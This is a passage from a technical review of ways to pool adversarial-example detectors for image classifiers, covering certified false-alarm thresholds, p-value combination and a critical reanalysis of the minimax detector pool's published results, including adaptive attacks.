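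The choice of second-stage model matters too. In rounds 3 and 6, the evaluators also tried random forests, which average the outputs of many decision trees. With all eligible detectors, the holdout loss was 0.148 in round 3 and 0.203 in round 6, well below that of the best single detector both times. In round 6, both LASSO and the SVM had done worse than that detector, so the pool contained useful information that those two models failed to extract. Forests limited to one team's detectors did worse, with losses of at least 0.233 in round 3 and 0.280 in round 6. A forest using only 5 of the 17 detectors in round 3 had a loss of 0.149, almost the same as the full set. Forests also suit pools because a tree uses only the order of a detector's scores, so it doesn't matter if one detector is overconfident. However, these results cover only two rounds, and a forest can still learn to rely on a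 detector that a new attack evades.

### Weights that vary with the input

Logistic regression gives each detector a fixed weight across all inputs, whereas a decision tree can use different detectors for different inputs. One tree from round 3 starts with detector 1, then uses detector 14 if detector 1 classifies the model as clean and detector 13 otherwise.

Chai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content*, calculate new weights for every input. Their five classifiers detect harmful text rather than altered text, but an attacker may reword a harmful text to get it past them. A language model first rephrases the text in several ways. Each classifier then scores the original and every rephrasing, and the final score is a weighted average of all these scores.

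The starting weights come from a formula that needs no labels. A version gets less weight if the classifiers disagree about it, and a classifier gets less weight if its scores vary between versions. Each version and each classifier contributes exp(−ασ²) to the logarithm of the weight, where σ² is the variance of its scores and α is a positive constant.

Suppose two classifiers give the original text scores of 0.1 and 0.7, and give a rephrasing 0.9 and 0.7. The variances are 0.09 and 0.01. With α = 10, the rephrasing gets about 1.6 times the weight of the original. This weighting helps because the rephrasing probably removed the wording that fooled one classifier. It would not help if the original fooled both classifiers equally, since their scores would then agree.

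A neural network then adjusts these weights using labelled examples. Chai and colleagues trained it on data that had not been used to train the classifiers, because a classifier looks more reliable on texts it was trained on than on new ones. They trained the network on three attacks and used a fourth as the new attack. The table shows results on a set of tweets labelled as rumours or not. The single classifiers also used the rephrasings.

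| Method | Accuracy, known attacks | Accuracy, new attack | Share of new attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single classifier | 78.9% | 69.2% | 23.1% |
| Pool with fixed weights | 84.6% | 81.7% | 14.8% |
| Pool with the formula only | 85.0% | 82.4% | 14.0% |
| Pool with formula and network | 85.6% | 82.9% | 13.2% |

Most of the gain came from pooling. Varying the weights added 1.2 percentage points on the new attack, or about eight of the 643 test tweets, and the label-free formula accounts for more than half of that. Using only the most confident classifier on each text let 16.5% of the new attacks succeed, more than with fixed weights.

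Unlike ENAD, this pool gained more over its best member on the new attack than on the known ones. Training on three different attacks may explain this. The new attack also changes the text at several levels, such as characters and words, and the training attacks had covered each level separately. The shift to the new attack was therefore probably smaller than the shift from FGSM to BIM was for ENAD's layer weights.

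### A threshold from natural inputs

A defender without any adversarial examples can set a pool's threshold like a single detector's, at a high quantile of the pool's scores on natural inputs. The false-alarm rate has to be very low when attacks are rare. If one input in 1,000 is adversarial, a pool that catches 95% of attacks and flags 1% of natural inputs raises more than ten false alarms for every attack it catches.

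A sample quantile is only an estimate, and the true false-alarm rate will exceed the target about half the time. To be more certain, the defender has to set the threshold higher. Wan and Yang use a rule that limits the risk of missing the target. Let α be the permitted false-alarm rate, δ the accepted risk of exceeding it, and n the number of natural inputs. The threshold is the k-th smallest score, where k is the smallest number that satisfies

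Σ C(n, i) (1 − α)ⁱ αⁿ⁻ⁱ ≤ δ, summed from i = k to n

The left side is the probability that at least k of the n natural scores fall below the true cut-off for α. The k-th smallest score is too low a threshold only when this happens.

The strictest choice is k = n, which sets the threshold at the highest natural score. The sum then has one term, (1 − α)ⁿ, so certifying a false-alarm rate of α requires at least n = ln δ / ln(1 − α) natural inputs, rounded up. With a 5% risk (δ = 0.05), that is 59 inputs for a false-alarm rate of 5%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%.

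A larger sample allows a less extreme threshold. With 50,000 natural images and a target false-alarm rate of 0.1%, 50 images would exceed the plain quantile threshold, while the certified rule allows 38. A larger sample also makes the threshold more stable. When Wan and Yang calibrated one set of detectors on different samples of 3,000 images, the false-alarm rate on test images ranged from 0.007% to 0.036%. With 20,000 images, it ranged from 0.024% to 0.031%.

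The certificate covers only natural inputs like those in the sample. Wan and Yang set the threshold of one baseline detector, GeoLID, to flag 0.5% of ordinary photographs, then tested it on satellite images, where it flagged 57% of the natural ones. Recalibrating on 3,000 satellite images reduced this to 0.2%, but also reduced the share of attacks caught from 84% to 29%.

### Combining p-values

Natural images can also be used to put scores from detectors with different units on a common scale, by converting each score to a p-value. A detector's p-value for an image is the share of natural images that score at least as high. The usual formula is (1 + number of natural images that score at least as high) / (n + 1), where n is the total number of natural images. Adding 1 to the count prevents a p-value of zero. A small p-value means the image's score would be unusual for a natural image.

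Bonferroni's method multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of detectors. Fisher's method multiplies all the p-values together and calculates how often independent detectors would give such a small product on natural images. For four detectors with a product of x, that probability is

x (1 + L + L²/2 + L³/6), where L = −ln x

| p-values of the four detectors | Bonferroni | Fisher |
|---|---|---|
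| 0.005, 0.30, 0.40, 0.60 | 0.020 | 0.044 |
| 0.06, 0.06, 0.06, 0.06 | 0.240 | 0.004 |

If the defender allows 3% false alarms, Bonferroni's method flags only the first image and Fisher's flags only the second. Bonferroni's method, much like the maximum rule, suits attacks that give one detector a high score, while Fisher's, much like adding log-likelihood ratios, suits attacks that slightly raise every detector's score.

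Fisher's method can exceed the permitted false-alarm rate when the detectors are dependent. Suppose the four detectors are copies of one program. The second image's four p-values are then a single piece of evidence, and the combined p-value should be 0.06, but Fisher's method still gives 0.004. With a permitted rate of 3%, it would flag about 12% of natural images. Bonferroni's method never exceeds the permitted rate, whatever the dependence, because the chance that at least one detector raises a false alarm cannot be more than the sum of the separate chances. With four copies, though, it would flag only 0.75% of natural images and so miss more attacks than necessary. When the detectors are independent, it is only slightly stricter than necessary. For a 5% target, it lets each of four detectors flag 1.25% of natural images, when 1.27% would meet the target exactly.

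Bonferroni's method also needs more data at low false-positive rates. With four detectors and a target rate of 0.1%, flagging an input requires a p-value of at most 0.00025 from at least one detector, which is impossible with fewer than 3,999 natural images.

A defender who can run all the detectors on the same natural images can handle their dependence more simply, by setting the threshold directly from the combined score's values on those images. This works for Fisher's product or any other combined score, and it does not require assuming independence, because those values already reflect whatever dependence the detectors have on natural inputs.

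### VoteAlign: a mean score with a second check

VoteAlign, Wan and Yang's own detector from 2026, sets its threshold with the certified rule. It protects CLIP, a model that matches images to text descriptions, by pooling three small detectors that take CLIP's internal features as input. The combined score is the mean of their scores after the rescaling on natural images.

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms, but if a natural image scores higher than an attack, no threshold can pass the natural image and still flag the attack. VoteAlign therefore adds a linear SVM that classifies images using 2,304 of CLIP's internal features. The system flags an image only if the mean score exceeds the threshold and the SVM also classifies the image as adversarial. Because the SVM can only cancel alarms, the certified false-alarm rate still holds, however closely the SVM and the mean score are related.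 However, the system misses any attack whose alarm the SVM cancels.

Wan and Yang fitted the rescaling and the threshold to natural images alone, but they trained the three detectors and the SVM on 8,000 pairs of natural and PGD-attacked images. They set the threshold on 50,000 natural images, with a target false-alarm rate of 0.1%, and tested it on another 100,000. VoteAlign raised 27 false alarms and caught 99.97% of successful attacks from a 40-step PGD. The best competing detector, TTP, raised 89 and caught 95.56%. Against APGD-DLR, a PGD variant with a different loss, VoteAlign caught 99.48% and TTP caught 59.08%.

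TTP had no attacked images to learn from, which accounts for an unknown part of the difference. All the test attacks also used the same L∞ budget as the training attacks, 3/255, so the results don't show whether VoteAlign works against attacks with other norms or larger perturbations.

Pooling the three small detectors added little. With the SVM check in place, the best one alone caught 99.92% of the PGD attacks, and all three together caught 99.96%, a difference of about one attack in 3,066. Wan and Yang also retrained the whole system ten times to compare its two parts. The averages below come from 100,000 natural images and 3,066 attacks.

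| Rule | False alarms | Missed attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score alone | 77 | 1.6 |
| SVM alone | 48 | 0.5 |
| Both must agree | 29 | 1.8 |

Requiring agreement removed more than 60% of the mean score's false alarms with almost no loss in detection. However, the three rules had different false-alarm rates. When Wan and Yang adjusted the thresholds so that each rule raised at most 30 false alarms, the mean score missed 3.0 attacks, the joint rule 1.7 and the SVM alone 0.9. The differences are tiny, and they used the test images to find those thresholds, which a defender could not do. Still, the joint rule improved on the mean score but not on the SVM. A defender who wanted a false-alarm rate of 0.03% could instead calibrate the SVM alone for that rate, which would take at least 10,000 natural images.

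### The threshold that the minimax rule leaves open

The minimax rule computes its weights from the detectors' scores for each input. It needs no training examples to set them, so it cannot overfit to a set of training attacks, although its detectors can. The rule outputs a score, so someone still has to choose the threshold for raising an alarm.

AUROC doesn't help with that decision because it summarises every possible threshold at once. A detector can have a high AUROC and still catch no attacks at low false-alarm rates. Suppose 1% of natural images score higher than every attack and the rest score lower than every attack. The AUROC is 99%, but a threshold that flags only 0.1% of natural images catches no attacks. The FPR at 95% TPR refers to a particular threshold, but researchers set that threshold using the attacks in the test, which a defender doesn't have in advance.

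The false-alarm rate at the obvious default threshold of 0.5 depends on how the detectors score natural images. With about 3,000 natural images, a defender could certify a false-alarm rate of 0.1% for the minimax score, as for any other score. But in the setting that Granese and colleagues describe, the defender cannot collect new images, so the supplier of the detectors would have to provide the threshold as well. Its false-alarm rate would hold only if the defender's natural images resembled the supplier's.

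## Does the minimax pool beat the strongest single detector?

The minimax pool performs more consistently across attacks than any of its members, although one member can do slightly better on a particular attack. The pool also beats NSS, the best detector outside it in these experiments, in most groups of simultaneous attacks, but several of its largest leads come from groups that contain an attack on which NSS fails almost completely. Neither version of the paper compares the minimax rule with a plain average of the same four scores.

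### The experiment

Granese and colleagues used two datasets of small colour images, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), each with ten classes. The classifier under attack, a standard image network called ResNet-18, correctly classified 93.3% of natural test images from CIFAR-10 and 95.5% from SVHN. The attacker had full access to the classifier but knew nothing about the detectors.

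The four members of the pool are small networks with three layers of 256 nodes. Their only input is the classifier's logits (its raw output for each class). All four were trained on natural images and PGD attacks with a single L∞ budget, 0.125 for CIFAR-10 and 0.25 for SVHN. They differ in the loss used to generate those attacks: ACE, KL, Fisher–Rao or Gini. Granese and colleagues chose weak members to show what the combining rule contributes.

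They trained NSS on PGD attacks with smaller L∞ budgets, 0.03125 for CIFAR-10 and 0.0625 for SVHN. For each dataset, they made 134 attacked versions of the test images and sorted them into 24 groups for MEAD, which requires a detector to catch every successful version of an image.

### Against its best member

Each detector in the pool handles some attacks badly. The Gini detector caught none of the images from a PGD attack with the Fisher–Rao loss and an L1 budget of 40. The other three did poorly against FGSM with the same loss and an L∞ budget of 0.5. The pool had an AUROC of 98.8% on the PGD attack and 99.2% on the FGSM attack. A defender who picked one detector in advance would have risked near-total failure on one of these attacks.

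In charts of the CIFAR-10 groups, the pool does better than each member throughout. However, Granese and colleagues concede in an appendix to the 2023 version that the pool is sometimes slightly less accurate than its best member, as with the PGD attack above. They suggest this may be due to the optimiser's stopping settings or because the rule uses the members' full probabilities instead of their verdicts.

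The optimiser is unlikely to explain the pool's poor result on this attack. Suppose the Gini detector gives an attacked image a score of 0.01 and the other three give it 0.98. The optimiser starts from equal weights, which give the mean score of 0.74, while the exact minimax score is 0.489. Stopping too early would leave the score too high, so with a threshold of 0.5 the pool would catch an attack that the exact rule misses. The 2024 version uses a different solver and has the same AUROC on this attack.

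The use of full probabilities explains the result better, because one confident miss can pull the combined score just below 0.5, as in this example. A typical natural image, with scores from 0.01 to 0.05, gets a combined score of 0.028, so the attacked image still ranks far above it. This fits the published figures for the same PGD attack, where a threshold that catches 95% of attacked images flags only 1.0% of natural ones. The pool probably lost accuracy because the 0.5 threshold was too high for it, not because it failed to tell the images apart.

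### Against NSS under simultaneous attacks

The table lists 13 of the 24 CIFAR-10 groups from the 2024 version. All the PGD groups use the four losses, and the L∞ groups add FGSM and BIM with the same losses.

| Attacks | NSS, AUROC | Pool, AUROC | NSS, FPR at 95% TPR | Pool, FPR at 95% TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1, budget 10 | 54.0% | 56.8% | 90.3% | 90.4% |
| L1, budget 40 | 76.1% | 92.1% | 67.3% | 26.4% |
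| L2, budget 0.25 | 53.2% | 57.2% | 91.2% | 90.3% |
| L2, budget 2 | 82.6% | 91.9% | 62.3% | 24.2% |
| L2, DeepFool | 57.0% | 82.3% | 91.7% | 53.7% |
| L2, Carlini–Wagner | 56.4% | 53.4% | 90.8% | 92.3% |
| L∞, 0.03125 | 83.0% | 82.3% | 55.3% | 59.8% |
| L∞, 0.0625 | 96.0% | 92.0% | 17.2% | 29.6% |
| L∞, 0.125, with Square Attack | 9.4% | 88.9% | 99.9% | 40.8% |
| L∞, 0.25 | 97.3% | 95.9% | 0.6% | 8.8% |
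| L∞, 0.3125, with Carlini–Wagner | 63.2% | 80.0% | 99.1% | 61.2% |
| L∞, 0.5 | 82.5% | 94.6% | 100.0% | 9.7% |
| Shifts and rotations | 88.5% | 82.7% | 38.8% | 52.4% |

The pool has a higher AUROC than NSS in 19 of the 24 groups. The mean AUROC, averaged first within each norm and then across norms as in the earlier comparison of single detectors, is 81.0% for the pool and 71.8% for NSS. The FPR at 95% TPR is 53.0% for the pool and 66.1% for NSS, so using the pool to catch 95% of attacked images would still reject about half of the natural ones.

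The 2023 abstract describes the pool as consistently better than individual detectors, which is too strong because NSS wins five groups. Both versions also state that the pool beats NSS on L1 and L2 attacks whatever the algorithm or budget. But on the Carlini–Wagner attack, the pool scores 53.4% and NSS scores 56.4%, neither much better than guessing. Granese and colleagues themselves list this group among those where a competitor did better.

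Both versions highlight the pool's 79.5-point gain over NSS in the group with an L∞ budget of 0.125, where the pool has 88.9% and NSS has 9.4%. That 9.4% comes entirely from the Square Attack. Against each of the other twelve attacks in the group, tested separately, NSS has an AUROC of at least 99.3% and narrowly beats the pool.

The result still shows a serious weakness in NSS, since an attacker could choose the Square Attack. The pool's AUROC against that attack is 91.2%. But the size of the gain is a poor guide to how the two compare on other attacks. NSS leads by 4.0 and 1.4 points in the L∞ groups at 0.0625 and 0.25, which do not include the Square Attack. Leaving out the group with the Square Attack reduces the pool's average lead over all norms from 9.2 to 6.1 points.

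The pool's other two wins in the L∞ groups have a similar explanation. At 0.3125, NSS has an AUROC of only 64.6% against the Carlini–Wagner attack. At 0.5, its AUROC is about 85% against FGSM with the Fisher–Rao and Gini losses, but at least 99.6% against each of the other ten attacks. That group also has the largest improvement in FPR, 90.3 points.

### One attack at a time

Granese and colleagues also tested the pool and NSS on each attack separately and report that the pool wins in the vast majority of cases. Counting the wins from the published AUROCs gives a closer result.

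| Norm | Pool higher | NSS higher | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 28 | 0 | 0 |
| L2 | 30 | 1 | 0 |
| L∞ | 23 | 48 | 3 |
| None | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 81 | 50 | 3 |

NSS beats the pool in most of the L∞ comparisons, but by less than one point in 32 of its 48 wins. Its largest lead on any attack is 5.9 points, while the pool's largest lead is 81.8 points, against the Square Attack.

The papers attribute NSS's strength on small L∞ attacks to its training on attacks with the same norm and a similar budget. The results for individual attacks don't support this well. Against PGD at 0.03125, the attack and budget NSS was trained on, the pool beats NSS with all four losses (99.1% to 92.3% with ACE). NSS narrowly wins the group at that budget because it beats the pool against FGSM with every loss. It also beats the pool against PGD at all budgets from 0.125 up, which are at least four times its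 training budget. A more likely explanation is that large L∞ changes disturb the pixel statistics NSS measures, regardless of their effect on the classifier's outputs.

### Why the SVHN figures need care

On SVHN, the pool has the higher published AUROC in 22 of 24 groups. NSS is below 50% in 19 of them, so the pool is mostly beating a detector that does worse than guessing. Some of the published NSS figures are also impossible.

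Suppose a threshold catches 95% of adversarial images and flags a share f of natural ones. Every adversarial image above the threshold outranks every natural image below it, so

AUROC ≥ 0.95 × (1 − f)

In the SVHN group with an L∞ budget of 0.0625, NSS has an FPR of 0.7% at 95% TPR. Its AUROC must therefore be at least 94.3%, but the published value is 88.9%. In the most extreme case, NSS trained with a budget of 0.5 has a published AUROC of 0.0% on the weakest L1 attacks, although its FPR of 3.1% would require an AUROC of at least 92.1%.

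For each budget used to train NSS on SVHN, the AUROC never exceeds the highest FPR in the same column. The highest AUROC and the highest FPR are often almost equal, at 35.4% and 35.5% for a training budget of 0.25, and 3.0% and 3.1% for 0.5. This pattern suggests that the AUROC calculation stopped partway along the ROC curve and left out the natural images with the lowest scores. If so, it would have left out 8.7% of natural images in the main comparison, making the AUROC of NSS up to 8.7 points too low.

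If this is right, the pool keeps most of its SVHN wins, because its leads are much larger than that. But at an L∞ budget of 0.0625, its published lead of 89.1% to 88.9% would become a loss of about eight points. A loss would agree with the FPR, which is 33.3% for the pool and 0.7% for NSS. The CIFAR-10 figures for NSS do satisfy the inequality.

The two measures can also disagree without any error, because the FPR reflects only one threshold. In the CIFAR-10 group with an L1 budget of 10, the pool has a higher AUROC, but the FPR of NSS is 0.1 points lower.

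### Attacks that the members trained on

The theory behind the rule assumes at least one effective detector for every attack. To test this case, Granese and colleagues used only PGD attacks with an L∞ budget and gave the pool one member for each loss in the attack. With all four losses, the AUROCs on CIFAR-10 were:

| Budget | NSS | Pool of four | Pool with NSS added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03125 | 87.3% | 95.6% | 95.3% |
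| 0.0625 | 97.8% | 97.3% | 97.1% |
| 0.125 | 99.6% | 96.8% | 97.1% |
| 0.25 | 99.6% | 96.5% | 96.8% |
| 0.3125 | 99.6% | 96.3% | 96.5% |
| 0.5 | 99.6% | 96.5% | 96.9% |

NSS beats the pool at five of the six budgets. The exception is 0.03125, which the 2024 version uses to illustrate this setting in its main text. At 0.125, where both the budget and the losses match those used to train the pool's members, the pool also has a higher FPR at 95% TPR, 7.8% against 0.6% for NSS.

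Gini attacks cause almost all of the shortfall. With only ACE, KL and Fisher–Rao attacks and the three matching detectors, the pool has an AUROC of 100.0% at 0.125, compared with 99.6% for NSS. Adding the Gini attack and the Gini detector lowers the pool's AUROC to 96.8%. A Gini attack leaves the classifier undecided, and so do some natural images. The Gini detector may give those natural images high scores. Because the minimax rule always uses the highest score, the other three detectors would not be able to cancel these false alarms. The FPR of around 8% is consistent with this, as the classifier gets 6.7% of natural test images wrong and is probably unsure about others.

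On SVHN, the pool has a higher published AUROC than NSS but a worse FPR at all six budgets. At budgets of 0.0625 and above, NSS has an FPR of 0.0%, which would require an AUROC of at least 95%, but its published AUROC values are 91.2% and 91.3%. The FPR is the more trustworthy measure here, and it favours NSS.

### Adding a fifth detector

The minimax rule needs no training, so a defender can add a detector at any time. In the 2023 version, Granese and colleagues added NSS to the pool and tested the expanded pool on the five CIFAR-10 groups where NSS had performed best.

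| Attacks | NSS alone | Pool | Pool with NSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2, Carlini–Wagner | 56.4% | 53.4% | 54.1% |
| L∞, 0.03125 | 83.0% | 82.3% | 89.9% |
| L∞, 0.0625 | 96.0% | 92.0% | 96.4% |
| L∞, 0.25 | 97.3% | 95.9% | 96.7% |
| Shifts and rotations | 88.5% | 82.7% | 87.3% |

The larger pool always has a higher AUROC than the original pool, and in two groups it also beats NSS. At 0.03125, its AUROC is nearly seven points above the better of the original pool and NSS, so NSS and the four networks must be detecting partly different images.

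Feature squeezing helped even more. It had beaten the pool on L1 and L2 attacks with small budgets, where the four networks are weak. Adding it to the pool raised the AUROC from 56.8% to 76.8% at an L1 budget of 10, from 57.1% to 76.0% at an L2 budget of 0.25, and from 53.4% to 86.4% against Carlini–Wagner. Both measures improved in all seven groups in that test.

These tests cover only groups in which the new detector had already beaten the pool, so they are the most favourable cases for adding it. They don't show, for example, how adding NSS would affect the pool in the group with the Square Attack, where NSS would give most attacked images low scores.

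The tests with matched losses are less selective, and their results are mixed. On CIFAR-10, adding NSS to the four networks slightly lowers the AUROC at the two smallest budgets and raises it at the other four, while the FPR improves at all six. On SVHN, adding NSS lowers the AUROC at every budget. The largest drop is at a budget of 0.0625, from 94.6% to 87.4%. The FPR also rises there, from 6.0% to 13.0%, so an error in the AUROC calculation alone can't explain the worse results. Yet at the same budget, adding NSS to a pool of only the KL and Gini detectors raises the AUROC from 94.4% to 99.6%.

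The drop is surprising because NSS alone separates these SVHN attacks from natural images almost perfectly. But the minimax rule depends on the size of a score as well as its rank. The example below shows how adding a detector that ranks two images correctly can make a pool that already ranked them correctly rank them incorrectly.

| | Attacked image | Natural image |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest and highest score in the pool | 0.01 and 0.99 | 0.20 and 0.30 |
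| Minimax score | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Score from the new detector | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Minimax score with the new detector | 0.50 | 0.53 |

The new detector gives both images high scores. This doesn't change the combined score of the attacked image, which already had a higher score, but it more than doubles the combined score of the natural one. Recalibrating the new detector's scores before adding it would reduce this risk. NSS may have raised the scores of natural images in this way on SVHN, but testing that would require the individual scores.

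### Which members matter

Granese and colleagues also tried the possible combinations of the four networks and NSS on the full set of MEAD groups. They concluded that the Gini detector is necessary but not sufficient. Pools without it did worse. The Gini detector is not a good detector by itself, but pairing it with even one other detector worked unexpectedly well.

The earlier toy example from Granese and colleagues helps explain this. Detectors trained on ACE attacks did worse on Gini attacks, and vice versa. The KL and Fisher–Rao detectors probably catch many of the same attacks as the ACE detector, so a pool of those three would offer little protection against Gini attacks.

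MEAD's design contributes to this result because 20 of the 24 groups include at least one Gini attack, and missing one on an image counts as missing the image entirely. The Gini detector might appear less important in a test with fewer Gini attacks.

### The members' training budget

The pool's lead over NSS on CIFAR-10 depends on the attacks used to train its members. Granese and colleagues retrained the four networks and NSS at six L∞ budgets. The table shows the resulting AUROCs averaged over all 24 groups, again first within each norm and then across norms.

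| Training budget | Pool | NSS |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03125 | 74.9% | 71.8% |
| 0.0625 | 81.9% | 72.1% |
| 0.125 | 81.0% | 71.8% |
| 0.25 | 74.9% | 71.2% |
| 0.3125 | 72.6% | 70.9% |
| 0.5 | 67.5% | 71.2% |

Across training budgets, NSS stays within 1.2 points, whereas the pool varies by more than 14 and falls behind NSS at the largest budget. The main comparison uses a budget of 0.125 for the pool, close to its best setting. A defender who receives ready-made detectors from a third party cannot choose this budget, and a pool of networks trained on unsuitable budgets could do worse than NSS even with an ideal combining rule.

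NSS still performs poorly against the Square Attack after retraining. In the group that includes this attack, NSS's AUROC rises from 9.4% to at most 33.8%, while the pool's AUROC is at least 69.0% at every training budget.

### Less familiar attacks

Granese and colleagues also tested the pool on a modified version of AutoAttack, a standard suite of attacks for measuring classifier robustness. It combines two variants of PGD with the Square Attack and FAB, which searches for the smallest change that fools the classifier. As in MEAD, the pool had to catch every successful version.

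| L∞ budget | MEAD group, AUROC | AutoAttack, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03125 | 82.3% | 75.7% |
| 0.0625 | 92.0% | 76.0% |
| 0.25 | 95.9% | 76.8% |
| 0.5 | 94.6% | 76.1% |

AutoAttack was harder for the pool at each of these budgets, even though it uses fewer kinds of attack, so the kind of attack matters more here than the number of kinds. The AutoAttack results also barely change with the budget. FAB may explain this, because it searches for the smallest change to an image that succeeds, and that change does not grow when larger ones are allowed. At the L∞ budgets, the pool would have to flag about 60% of natural images to catch 95% of the attacked ones. There are no AutoAttack results for NSS, so this test shows a weakness in the pool but not whether NSS does better.

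### The missing baselines

Neither version compares the minimax rule with a mean, median, maximum or vote over the same four detectors, which is the most important gap in the evidence. The experiments show that a pool of four weak networks can often beat NSS, but not that the minimax weights are responsible. The mean would have been easy to include, because both solvers start from equal weights and so compute it before their first step.

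It isn't obvious which rule would win. The table shows four possible lists of scores.

| Scores of the four members | Mean | Minimax |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01, 0.98, 0.98, 0.98 | 0.74 | 0.49 |
| 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.98 | 0.25 | 0.49 |
| 0.30, 0.30, 0.30, 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

Suppose only one member detects an attack, as in the second row, and all four give a natural image intermediate scores, as in the third. The minimax rule ranks the attack above the natural image, but the mean does not. If instead three members detect an attack, as in the first row, and one raises a false alarm on a natural image, as in the second, the mean clearly separates them but the minimax rule gives both the same score. If nearly all natural images have scores like those in the last row, both rules rank every attack correctly and their AUROCs are equal. The outcome depends on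 how often each pattern occurs, which published averages for the whole pool do not show.

The Gini detector's complete miss on the Fisher–Rao attack resembles the first row, where the mean would be safer at a threshold of 0.5. The FGSM attack that three members detected poorly is closer to the second row, where the minimax rule does better. Comparing the two rules on the existing test images would show which works better for these two datasets.

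Another missing baseline is a single network trained on attacks with all four losses. The pool's members were trained on four kinds of PGD attack, and the papers mention no such variety in the training of NSS. Some of the pool's lead may come from this broader training rather than from combining scores. In the toy example, a detector trained on both ACE and Gini attacks was 66.3% accurate on ACE attacks and 79.8% on Gini attacks. Detectors trained on only one kind did better on that kind but worse on the other, so mixed training improved the worst case, which is also the purpose of a pool. The supplier of the detectors could train such a network even if the defender can't retrain anything.

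The papers also report no error bars. Differences of less than a percentage point, such as 83.0% against 82.3% at the smallest L∞ budget, could be due to chance in training the detectors.

### Later work

In the seminar abstract *Optimal Zero-Shot Detector for Multi-Armed Adversarial Attacks*, Granese describes the framework as combining the available detectors' knowledge "to guarantee a robust detection algorithm". The evidence for robustness on images still comes from one research group, which tested one classifier architecture on two datasets of small images. Granese and colleagues left larger datasets to future work, and no independent replication on images seems to have appeared since.

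The closest successor, *MOSAIC* (Dubois, Yvon and Piantanida, 2024), uses the same kind of mixture to detect text written by language models. Piantanida is also an author of the image papers. Each member of the pool is a language model that gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). There are far more than two possible tokens, so the simple formula based on the lowest and highest scores does not apply. The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm instead sets new weights at each position in the text. The method then compares how surprising the actual token is under the mixture with how surprising a token from a reference model would be on average, and classifies text that is less surprising than expected as machine-written.

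Dubois and colleagues illustrate why the best single detector is a demanding standard. An earlier method, Binoculars, uses a fixed pair of language models. With different pairs from the Falcon family, its AUROC on text by GPT-4 ranged from 29.3% to 96.9%, averaging 67.5%. Two large models worked best for GPT-4 text, and two small ones for ChatGPT text. Someone who does not know which system wrote a text cannot reliably pick the best pair in advance, so a pool can be useful without matching it. The same applies to a defender who doesn't know which attack to expect. Dubois and colleagues also compared their pool with a naive way of combining the models, a comparison the image papers lack. But their pool combines predictions about words, not judgements about whether an image is adversarial, so its performance can't substitute for a replication on images.

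## When the attacker also targets the detectors

In an adaptive attack, an attacker who knows both the classifier and the detectors looks for an alteration that fools all of them at once. The minimax pool does badly against this kind of attack. In one CIFAR-10 group that Granese and colleagues tested, its AUROC fell from 95.9% to 36.5%.

### The redundancy argument

Granese and colleagues accept that adaptive attacks on single detectors count in favour of other kinds of defence, but they argue that a pool of detectors has the advantage of redundancy. If several detectors recognise the same kind of attack, the attacker has to fool all of them, which they expect to take substantial resources and perhaps be "prohibitively expensive". The attacker also needs complete and current knowledge of the pool, because the defender can add a detector at any time. They leave the question of how many resources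 the attacker would need to future work.

Redundancy only helps if fooling one detector leaves the others mostly unaffected, which is unlikely in this pool because all four networks use only the classifier's outputs. An alteration that makes those outputs look natural can fool all four together. Including the networks in an attack also adds little computation, since each has roughly 130,000 weights, about 1% as many as the ResNet-18 classifier.

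### Results against informed attackers

Granese and colleagues ran one test in which each attack targeted the classifier and a single detector, and another in which each attack targeted the classifier and all four detectors. The MEAD rule still applied, so the pool had to catch every version of an image that fooled the classifier. They tried four settings for how much weight the attacks gave the detectors relative to the classifier. The table gives the pool's AUROC on CIFAR-10 for the setting that did the most damage overall.

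| Attacks | Detectors not targeted | One detector at a time | All four together |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1, budget 10 | 56.8% | 53.1% | 50.5% |
| L1, budget 40 | 92.1% | 54.4% | 49.1% |
| L2, budget 2 | 91.9% | 54.6% | 49.0% |
| L∞, 0.03125 | 82.3% | 45.3% | 40.2% |
| L∞, 0.0625 | 92.0% | 44.3% | 37.9% |
| L∞, 0.125, with Square Attack | 88.9% | 48.6% | 38.5% |
| L∞, 0.25 | 95.9% | Not reported | 36.5% |
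| L∞, 0.5 | 94.6% | 62.1% | 36.7% |

The pool usually does better as the alterations get larger if the attacker ignores the detectors, but this advantage disappears when the attacker targets them too. At an L1 budget of 10, targeting the detectors made little difference because the pool was already close to guessing. At a budget of 40, targeting them lowered the pool's performance by 43 points.

These figures give some support for redundancy. In 17 of the 19 groups with both results, the pool did better when attacks targeted one detector at a time than when they targeted the whole pool, and at an L∞ budget of 0.5 the difference was 25 points. But 62.1% is still a poor result, and at a budget of 0.0625, targeting single detectors reduced the pool's result to 44.3%, so an attacker did not have to fool the whole pool at once to defeat it.

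The attacker's choice of setting also matters. In the L∞ group at 0.25, the AUROC with all four detectors targeted ranged from 36.5% to 65.4% depending on the setting, so a defender has to plan for the lowest figure.

MEAD counts only the lowest score among the surviving versions of each image, so the AUROC can fall below 50% even if the pool doesn't systematically mistake attacks for natural images. If the pool gave independent random scores to twelve versions of each image, its AUROC would be 1/13, or 7.7%. Still, giving every input the same score would yield an AUROC of 50%, and the pool was below that in 15 of the 20 groups when attacks targeted all four detectors.

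These results only partly show how hard it is to fool the classifier and the detectors together. MEAD discards versions that fail to fool the classifier, and Granese and colleagues do not report how many versions remained or how much computation the attacks took. Fooling the detectors may have made many attacks fail against the classifier, as happened with Kalita and Singh's consistency score. If so, the pool would protect the system better than its AUROC indicates.

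Adding a detector that the attacker doesn't know about is more promising, but the experiments do not test it. Suppose an attack lowers four known detectors' scores to 0.01, while a fifth, unknown detector gives 0.99. The minimax score is 0.50 and the mean is 0.21. If natural images typically score 0.05, a threshold of 0.3 catches the attack with the minimax rule but not with the mean. NSS might be a suitable fifth detector because it examines pixels instead of the classifier's outputs. This protection lasts only until the attacker learns about the new detector.

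### Retraining the detectors

Granese and colleagues also retrained the four networks on adaptive PGD attacks, then tested them on the L∞ group at 0.25, where the original pool had done worst.

| Detector | AUROC | FPR at 95% TPR |
|---|---|---|
| ACE | 35.7% | 96.5% |
| KL | 30.6% | 97.0% |
| Fisher–Rao | 26.3% | 97.4% |
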